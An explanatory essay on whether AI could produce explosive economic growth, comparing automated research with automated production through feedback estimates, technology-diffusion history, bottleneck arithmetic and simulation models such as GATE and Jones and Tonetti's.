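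The paper's two estimates support opposite answers. The estimate based on total computing power is 2.58, which satisfies the condition in the first row if r is above one, but the estimate based on the number of experiments is about zero, which would rule out an explosion for any ordinary value of β.

More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself. It reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment, but it also makes the newest models more powerful for the same computing power, so a full-sized experiment on them needs as much as before. A company that spends ten times as much computing power on research as on its largest training run can do ten full-sized experiments both before and after the software improves. Researchers could get around this limit by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for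 large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this.

The data on computing power are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Both assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

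Past software progress may also have depended on growth in computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of model size. The rest came from changes that improve efficiency more in larger models.

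All the estimates of r come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to software might not have appeared on a fixed number of chips. This is probably the sceptics' best evidence, though it weakens the case for an explosion in software alone more than the case for one that includes chips. An explosion that includes chips would still require companies to get the chips and data centres built, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

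### How quickly the loop can turn

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped with the next one. In practice, AI developers have to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that output or capability can't become infinite by a particular date unless the delay shrinks towards zero.

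Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to develop and is twice as capable as the last, and each later generation doubles capability again in half the time of the one before. The generations then take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which adds up to infinitely many doublings in 24 months. If no generation can take less than 3 months, capability doubles only four times in those 24 months, reaching 16 times its starting level. After that it keeps growing 16-fold every year, which is very fast, but the growth rate no longer increases.

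Growth could keep accelerating forever with a fixed generation time if each generation improved by a larger factor than the last, but it would never become infinite by any particular date. Ord gives the example of a system whose rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). The usual models exclude this possibility because their rate of improvement is proportional to a fixed power of A.

Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also shorten it, but nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

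### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published in September 2026, tries to measure the feedback while people still do much of the research. Its test is whether progress would accelerate if companies added no more people or chips. That happens if

r × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) > 1

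Cunningham and his co-authors set r at about one, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

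The actual effect seems to be smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public score rose by 16 points. In a survey, the company's staff said Claude had made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and Claude had contributed nothing at the start, each point would correspond to a productivity gain of only about 9 per cent. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, the gain per point would be about 4 per cent.

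But the calculation can easily give the opposite result. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors list, software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by the survey. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower.

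Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that the gains have not reached the threshold but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave it an 8 per cent chance.

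*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points out that a few generations of faster progress would not show that progress will keep accelerating. AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose running a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that step may accelerate for a while, but even if the step eventually needs no computing power, the model will be only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes such episodes, which it calls growth spurts, as very likely.

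The acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI may improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, and much more slowly where good feedback is scarce or expensive, as in biology. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

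## From faster discovery to faster growth in output

A discovery adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to produce something. The effect of faster research on output therefore depends on how quickly firms can put new ideas to use and how much of the economy those ideas improve.

### After the research

Suppose researchers find a cheaper car battery after five years of work. Engineers then test it for three years, and the manufacturer takes another four to build a plant. If cars last 15 years and every new car has the battery once the plant opens, half of all cars will have it 7.5 years later. Reaching that point takes 19.5 years in total, and would still take 14.5 if AI made the research instantaneous.

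A long delay only postpones faster growth. If AI doubled the flow of useful discoveries in 2027 and each one took 15 years to reach the economy, their contribution to growth would double in 2042. Limited capacity is a more serious problem. Hospitals, for example, can enrol only so many patients in drug trials at a time. If the trials are full, doubling the number of candidate drugs would mostly lengthen the queue, although companies could still gain by choosing the best candidates from a longer list.

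Replacing equipment also causes delay. A firm will scrap a working machine only if buying and running a new one costs less than running the old one. If the old machine costs $10 per unit of output to run, and a new one costs $6 per unit to run and $5 per unit to buy, the firm keeps the old machine. At the 5 per cent yearly wear that Jones and Tonetti assume, replacing everything as it wears out takes about 20 years. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would double its output every four years, so firms would probably have to scrap a lot of equipment before it wears out.

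Software avoids much of this, since a company can send its customers an improved AI model the day it finishes testing. The customers may still have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it.

### Electricity and computers

The first American central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David. Electricity's share of factory power passed 50 per cent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929, as David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

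Older factories ran on steam or water, with overhead shafts and belts carrying the power to the machines. At first, many owners kept this system and added electric motors that each drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But most existing plants still ran well enough that replacing them didn't pay until the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and investment conditions were good.

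American manufacturing TFP then grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent. Electricity was only one cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour much more expensive, and David and Wright argue that this also pushed firms to reorganise.

Computers took less time, but still decades. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* uses Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor, around 1970, as the comparable starting point. American productivity growth did not clearly pick up until the mid-1990s. But Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computers with steam and electricity and found that computers' contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995.

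Newer technologies seem to spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 41 years after invention. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005.

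### How far firms have adopted AI

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks. The share that had recently used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business. On that broader question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 25.0 per cent a year later (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

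Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Using the same survey, Willison calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October. The share of firms that use AI therefore understates the share of workers whose employers use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and those firms employed 32 per cent of workers.

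Other sources give higher figures because they count different things. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares the Census survey with data from Ramp, a business payments company. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all US firms, November 2026 | Used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
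| Census Bureau, US firms with 250 or more employees, October 2026 | Used AI in the past two weeks | 41% |
| Ramp, its US business customers, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |

If the Census figure for all firms keeps rising by almost 8 percentage points a year, it will reach 50 per cent in early 2030, a little over seven years after the launch of ChatGPT. Electricity took nearly 40 years to supply half of factory power. This comparison overstates how quickly AI is spreading relative to electricity, because the Census counts a firm as a user if it has used AI at all in the past two weeks, while the electricity figure measures the share of power supplied. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about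 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. So although adoption is fast by historical standards, most firms have probably not yet reorganised around AI as factories did around electric motors.

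### The double bottleneck

Even after firms adopt new ideas, faster research in a few fields may do little for total output. Benjamin Jones points out that bottlenecks limit progress inside each field and again when the economy combines the results of all fields, which he calls a "double bottleneck". He attributes the second to cost disease, which gives slow-growing sectors more and more weight in total output.

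Suppose an economy has three sectors of equal size. Productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in one sector and by 1 per cent in the other two. Workers can move freely between sectors, and σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the sectors' products, is 0.5. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the levels of productivity, each starting at 1, output per worker is

[ ⅓·A₁^(−1/2) + ⅓·A₂^(−1/2) + ⅓·A₃^(−1/2) ]^(−2)

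| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Aggregate growth, one fast sector | Aggregate growth, two fast sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 25% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 12% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The fast sector becomes more than 17 times as productive over the 30 years, but output per worker rises only 2.3-fold. Output per worker rises 5-fold if two sectors are fast, and more than 17-fold if all three are. Speeding up the last sector adds more than speeding up the first two combined.

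Much of the growth in the example comes from workers leaving the fast sector. Its share of the workforce falls along with its share of spending, from 33 to 12 per cent. If nobody could change sector, growth would fall to 1.3 per cent by year 30.

The example optimistically assumes that the fast sector keeps growing at 10 per cent a year for three decades. If ideas get harder to find, that growth would slow as well.

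A similar gap between one sector and the whole economy appeared in the 1920s. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 per cent in American manufacturing but by only 22 per cent in the private economy overall. Within manufacturing, the gains were unusually broad. David and Wright found that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, because many kinds of factory could use electric motors.

One general invention can improve most fields, so they don't all need their own breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues that the drag from slow sectors is overrated, though it also cautions against certainty about explosive growth. The strength of the drag depends on σ and on whether AI leaves large sectors such as construction or personal care behind.

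### How much growth comes from research?

Some economists doubt that formal research is the main source of growth. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They think a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect AI to add more by automating ordinary work.

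Their main evidence is an account of American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022:

| | Percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9 | 100% |
| More equipment per worker | About 0.9 | About half |
| TFP growth | 0.8 | 42% |
| – of which private research | 0.2 | 11% |
| – of which public research | 0.2 | 11% |

The figure for private research comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the figure for public research comes from a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who attribute about a quarter of TFP growth to public research. Together, private and public research account for about half of TFP growth but only a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

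They add that American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on equipment and buildings and $1 trillion on research. This ratio matches the relative contributions of capital and private research in the table. One per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, which they think is probably around five times the effect of one per cent more research.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can take over all research. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The other eight, such as preparing tissue samples, needed physical skills, long-term planning or other abilities that AI lacked.

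One reply is that this kind of accounting undercounts research. It treats new equipment as a separate source of growth, but firms buy much of that equipment because better technology makes it worth having. If labour's share of income is 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.7 per cent, including the effect of the investment it prompts. On that basis, research accounts for about 35 per cent of growth in output per hour, instead of Erdil and Barnett's 20 per cent. If all TFP growth came from research, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the share would be about 70 per cent. Erdil and Barnett find that assumption hard to believe, because TFP differs between countries and periods for many other reasons. The true share is probably between 20 and 70 per cent.

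Research spending is also a poor guide to the value of research. Erdil and Barnett themselves say that most of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for it. Companies have little reason to count that wider benefit, so they will spend less on research than would be best for the economy.

By their own numbers, extra work even seems to be worth more in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If 1 per cent more labour raises output five times as much as 1 per cent more research, then an extra dollar of labour raises output about four times as much in research as elsewhere. But research takes longer to raise output, and production has far more labour to automate.

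A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, argues that AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI automates. AI researchers are expensive, and AI companies understand their work well. Failures also matter less in research than in work such as surgery, because one successful idea can make up for many failed ones. If automated research then led several years sooner to AI that could do accounting or drive lorries, broad automation would be partly a result of faster research.

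Evidence from 2026 somewhat supports this reply, since AI already does a far larger share of the research work at Anthropic than of work in the economy. But AI companies do only a small part of the world's research. Most medical scientists still work in laboratories, so Erdil and Barnett may still be right about research as a whole.

### Learning by doing

Some research and many everyday improvements, such as faster ways to assemble a product, need information that people can get only by making or using things. Economists call this learning by doing.

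Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20 per cent each time the total number ever made doubles. If production grows by 5 per cent a year, that total doubles about every 14 years and the cost falls by 1.6 per cent a year. If production grows by 40 per cent a year, the total doubles about every two years and the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

AI that automates factories would speed up learning by doing because it would raise production. AI that only studies factories would help less, although it might learn more from each unit produced. Learning by doing therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation would raise productivity even without more formal research.

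Output of new products may also grow slowly because producers have little experience making them. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, notes that producers make a new product in small quantities while it is still expensive, so they gain experience slowly. They may find it easier to expand production of something already past the prototype stage.

### New goods and GDP

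Trammell uses this point in a broader argument that even full automation need not raise measured GDP growth. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 per cent of spending, producing 1 per cent more of it adds 0.2 per cent to GDP.

In his example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by only 1 per cent a year once they are established. People value extra food less as it becomes abundant, so they spend more of their income on music. GDP growth falls to 3 per cent when music takes half of spending and to 1.4 per cent when it takes nine-tenths. But people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

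This resembles cost disease, but it doesn't require any task to remain human. Even if machines made everything, growth could slow if people kept moving their spending to new goods whose output was harder to expand. Faster research might even contribute to the slowdown, because researchers who work on more products have less time for each. In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet GDP growth never rises because people have already moved on to newer goods. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free in practice, but readers spend their money on new books.

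New goods can also raise GDP growth if their production expands faster than average. Trammell sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, keeps GDP growth from ever exceeding ten times its current rate. If fixed supply doesn't limit growth in this way, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth stays below that level anyway, even with full automation. The overall chance that it stays below that level is therefore about one-half. He also thinks growth could peak at a million times today's rate or more, partly because an octopus can have 250,000 offspring in a year. This wide range is more informative than the odds, since nobody knows what people would buy in an economy thousands of times richer.

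This problem differs from ordinary measurement error, which statisticians can reduce. In August 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Better data would correct that error, but measured growth would still slow after the invention of string quartets even if the data were perfect.

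GDP is still useful for comparing countries in the same year, or one country over time. It should also work reasonably well during partial automation over the next decade, when most spending will probably still go to familiar goods. It is a much weaker guide to a fully automated economy, where growth of 3 per cent could mean that a bottleneck had held production back or that people were buying new kinds of goods.

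Valuing everything at today's prices wouldn't solve the problem. If the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at today's prices would rise enormously, though few people would be much better off. Trammell suggests choosing a measure to suit the question, such as energy use for the physical scale of the economy. For living standards, he prefers a measure that combines interest rates with how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

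## The two routes compared on equal assumptions

A fair comparison of automated production with automated research has to give AI the same abilities on both routes and use the same σ.

### The same experiment on both routes

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of costs, σ is 0.5, and all the people and machines it frees move to the remaining tasks. If the tasks are in production, output rises by a factor of 2.25 and then grows at its old rate. If they are in research, new ideas arrive 2.25 times as fast at first. With r at one third, the extra growth fades, and technology ends up about 1.3 times as advanced as it would have been.

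Automating production also delivers its gain sooner. If firms took ten years to adopt the AI, growth would be about 8 percentage points higher in each of those years. With automated research, technology is only 10 per cent ahead of its old path after ten years, even if firms use every new idea immediately.

When AI automates the same share of costs on both routes, automating research raises research effort by the same factor that automating production raises output. Technology eventually rises by that factor to the power r. Automating production therefore gives the larger long-run gain if r is below one, and automating research does if r is above one. Changing σ or the automated share changes the size of the gap but never reverses the order.

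However, AI might automate a larger share of research than of production. To match the long-run gain from automating a third of production, AI would have to automate about 70 per cent of research costs if r is one third, and 49 per cent if r is three fifths. Machines already account for about a third of research costs, so reaching 70 per cent would mean perfecting those machines and taking over more than half of human researchers' work.

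### Dollar for dollar

Research is about 3 per cent of GDP, so a third of its costs is about 1 per cent of GDP. Automating production tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP, with the same σ of 0.5, would raise output by only 2 per cent. The research route passes that gain in less than two years if firms use new ideas at once, or in about 17 years if each idea takes 15 years to reach the economy.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows what happens if AI automates the same dollar value of production as it does of research in the previous column.

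| Assumptions | Production, same share of costs | Research, same share of costs, long run | Production, same number of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, r = 1/3, a third automated | 125% | 31% | 2.0% |
| σ = 0.3 | 78% | 21% | 1.4% |
| σ = 0.75 | 406% | 72% | 4.1% |
| r = 3/5 | 125% | 63% | 2.0% |
| r = 1.2 | 125% | 165% | 2.0% |
| A sixth automated | 44% | 13% | 1.0% |
| Two-thirds automated | 800% | 108% | 4.1% |

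In every row, automating research yields a much larger gain per dollar saved than automating production. A saving of 1 per cent on research costs is worth 0.03 per cent of GDP. A saving of that size in production raises output by about 0.03 per cent, while in research it pays for 1 per cent more effort, which eventually raises technology by r per cent. Research therefore yields the larger gain per dollar whenever r is above about 0.03.

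Erdil and Barnett's comparison of research with ordinary labour implies an r of about 0.12, and even this sceptical estimate is four times the threshold.

If AI can do only a limited amount of work, an hour of that work eventually adds more to output when it is spent on research. But if AI can do the same share of the work in both production and research, automating production brings the larger gain, because there is over 30 times as much production work as research work.

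### Both routes at once

In practice, AI will automate some of both production and research. Suppose research uses the same mix of tasks as production and receives a fixed share of output. Automating a third of the tasks in each multiplies output by 2.25 directly and also speeds up research. The richer economy then pays for more research, which raises output further. With r at one third, output ends up 3.4 times as high as it would have been, compared with 2.95 times if the two gains were multiplied without this feedback. This is still a level effect, since AI takes over no further tasks.

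Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens when automation continues. In their model, research turns part of the economy's output into ideas. The ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy can pay for more research. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and r at one third, and run the model at two speeds. Machines improve relative to people either at the average rate for US private business since 1950 or, throughout the economy, as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

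| March 2026 draft | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
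| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

On the faster path, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, assuming the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth on both paths eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year.

The draft carries a warning that its numbers may change, and they already have. In slides from May, Jones shows growth of 13 per cent by 2040 on the faster path, instead of 9.6 per cent, while growth on the slower path is almost the same as in the draft.

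The dates on the faster path also need adjusting. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, but actual growth since then has been much lower. If machines of every kind began in 2027 to improve like computers, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

The last row of the table shows why growth explodes on the faster path. When output rises by 1 per cent, the economy does 1 per cent more research, which eventually adds a third of a per cent to the stock of ideas. On the slower path, 1 per cent more ideas makes machines 4.13 per cent better and people 0.5 per cent better. Once firms have invested and automated in response, output per person is about 2.9 per cent higher. Each 1 per cent rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of about 0.95 per cent, a third of 2.9. On the faster path the further rise is 2.06 per cent, so each round of the feedback is larger than the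 last.

Bottlenecks slow even this strong feedback. A simplified one-equation version of the faster path would reach infinity in about 23 years, but the full simulation takes nearly 40 because AI must first take over almost all of the tasks people still do.

With a feedback of 0.95 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, growth on the slower path eventually rises from near 2 per cent a year to 0.95/0.05, or 19 per cent, although it takes far longer than a century to get there. This long-run figure is extremely sensitive to the feedback. It would be 9 per cent with a feedback of 0.9 and 4 per cent with 0.8, while a feedback above 1 would make growth explode. Nobody can measure the underlying quantities precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the slow start is a more useful result than the eventual growth rate.

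The model can't show how much of the acceleration comes from each route. In the model, research uses ordinary output, so anything that automates the production of goods automates research to the same extent. Real research is mostly mental work, and AI might automate it earlier than the rest of the economy, or later if laboratory work proves hard to automate.

### Is the faster path fast enough?

Both speeds come from data that end in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Even on the faster path, firms take about 17 years to automate half of the remaining human tasks. Someone who expects capable general-purpose robots by about 2030 would expect firms to automate most of those tasks within a few years, and growth would then pass 10 per cent well before 2040.

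Coey points to features of AI that the model leaves out. The model has one stock of ideas, so AI research can't improve AI faster than it improves other technologies, such as tractors. It has no digital workers that companies can copy as they buy more chips. It also keeps λ and β at their historical values, although AI might change them. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

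Adoption so far gives no reason to expect automation to go faster than the faster path. Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that people used AI for about 1.4 per cent of all work in mid-2026. That share has risen by less than half a percentage point a year since the launch of ChatGPT, whereas on the slower path AI takes over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The case for much faster automation therefore depends on what AI will soon be able to do. The evidence for this is strong in software and mathematics, but much thinner for physical work.

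### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE*, the simulation model from Epoch AI, includes the digital workers that Coey asks for. In the model, the world invests in chips and in research on chips and AI software. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work, and digital workers run on the chips not needed for training. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub describes its central mechanism as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate, the way it accumulates machines.

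GATE predicts far faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do. Using the model's default settings, Epoch AI finds that growth can pass 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and that growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of them. In a more cautious version, investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth in that version is still 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks.

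Jones, by contrast, writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". Part of the disagreement is about how long the growth has to last. At GATE's default σ of about 0.61, unlimited AI work on 30 per cent of tasks raises the economy's effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold. If this happened over five years, effective labour would grow by 20 per cent a year during that time and then stop growing. Much of GATE's early growth could therefore be a very large, rapid one-off rise in the level of output, which is compatible with Jones's claim about lasting growth.

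The level effect arrives quickly because GATE assumes enormous investment. A planner with full knowledge of the future decides how much the world invests, and the best amount for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, the investment plan for OpenAI's Stargate data centres was $500 billion. Adding uncertainty and underinvestment in research to the model lowers initial investment only to about 15 per cent of world output.

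The default settings also give growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says the model's results are not its forecasts and recommends using them to understand how investment, automation and growth affect one another.

GATE comes closer than Jones and Tonetti's model to isolating the production route, because it leaves out research on everything except chips and AI software. Medicine, materials and farming don't improve in the model, which makes its predicted growth too slow. But GATE also assumes that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other new equipment, which makes its predicted growth too fast. The missing equipment matters more in the early years, since much of the world's work is physical and robots take time to build.

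### What each route needs

The requirements below all use σ = 0.5. The first two rows show what would produce a single decade of growth at each rate, starting from 2 per cent a year. They assume that AI becomes infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over and that firms use new ideas at once. The other rows show what lasting growth would require, assuming a constant population, people who don't improve at the tasks they keep, and enough investment to keep up with automation.

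| What has to happen | 3% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decade: share of production costs automated at the start | 5% | 31% | 70% |
| One decade: share of research costs automated at the start | 34% | 83% | 99% |
| Lasting: remaining human production tasks automated each year | 1.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Lasting: remaining human research tasks automated each year, r = 1/3 | 2.7% | 9% | 27% |
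| Lasting: remaining human research tasks automated each year, r = 3/5 | 1.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Lasting: both kinds of task automated at the same pace, r = 1/3 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Machines do all production: yearly output per dollar of machines | $0.40 | $0.75 | $1.75 |

Automating research can more easily sustain fast growth over a century than produce it within a decade. Ten years of 10 per cent growth would require research to go 36 times as fast, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For lasting growth, the required pace of automation is less than twice as fast for research tasks as for production tasks, and the two paces are equal if r is three fifths.

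The research rows for lasting growth include the new equipment that firms buy when technology improves. With labour's share of income at 0.6, technology has to grow by only 6 per cent a year for output per person to grow by 10 per cent a year. This is why the 9 per cent in the table is below the 14.5 per cent needed for technology to grow by 10 per cent a year.

Automation can be much slower if it covers both production and research. The human share of tasks would then have to fall by 3.2 per cent a year, halving about every 22 years, compared with every 14 years for production alone and every 8 for research alone. But 3.2 per cent is still almost twice the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past 70 years.

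The last row keeps the earlier rates of investment and wear. For comparison, a dollar of capital now earns about 14 cents a year.

### Signs in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether growth is about to take off. If machines were replacing people throughout the economy, productivity growth should rise, capital should earn a growing share of income, and computers and software should become a growing share of capital. He concluded that a take-off was not near.

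An earlier working-paper version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* reports seven tests of whether a singularity was approaching, five of which were negative. The two positive tests concerned capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reaches 20 per cent a year when capital earns about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would not reach 80 per cent until around 2100.

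Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates these tests every month with 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Indicator | If automated production drives growth | If automated research drives growth | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
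| Output and TFP growth | Rise as firms adopt AI | Rise later, as firms use new ideas | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% under full automation | Barely moves | Strong |
| Capital's share of the cost of electronics, including suppliers | Approaches 100% as machines build machines | Barely moves | Neutral |
| Machines' share of research costs | Need not change | Rises | Not included |
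| Real interest rates | Rise | Rise once people expect faster growth | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Rises | Rises if AI research needs many more chips | Mild |

The strong reading for capital's share does not mean that the share has started rising faster. The lab compares each indicator with what would probably have happened if its earlier trend had stopped in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The lab describes capital's share as continuing its historical trend.

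Growth could also take off without much change in capital's share. On Jones and Tonetti's main path, the share settles at around 36 per cent even when growth explodes, because the few remaining human tasks become very valuable. Trammell and Korinek give another example where machines build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce what consumers buy. If capital accounts for a third of the cost of consumer goods and the number of machines grows by 15 per cent a year, consumption can grow by 5 per cent a year while labour keeps two-thirds of the income from making those goods. This is a special case, because it requires σ between capital and labour to equal exactly one in consumer goods.

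None of the 12 indicators would reveal much about the research route in its early years. About two-thirds of research spending goes to people's pay, and that pay equals about 2 per cent of GDP. Even if machines took over all the work these people do, capital's share of national income would rise by only about 2 percentage points. The change would be obvious in the accounts of laboratories and technology companies, so the best early sign would be a rising machine share of research costs, followed by finished results that arrive faster. Higher TFP growth would come later, and by itself would not show which route had caused it.

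The electronics indicator is the most useful for the production route. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A reading close to 100 per cent would mean that machines could make more machines almost without human labour. In July 2026 the indicator was flat or falling slightly.

### What forecasters expect

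In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office included an AI productivity gain in its main forecast for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. CSIS warns that government budgets could suffer if the gain fails to appear.

Technology companies' spending implies much more optimism about growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an estimate that average growth would have to rise from 2 to 7 per cent a year to justify the investment plans of the five largest data-centre builders. These companies spent roughly $380 billion in 2025 and may spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. The estimate assumes that they are investing the right amount and can build without delays. But they may be overspending because each fears falling behind the others, so the 7 per cent is better read as the growth their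 plans require than as a forecast.

Economists expect far less. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the 69 economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work by then. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was only 3.5 per cent. They were very unsure about it, with an 80 per cent range for 2050 of 1 to 7 per cent.

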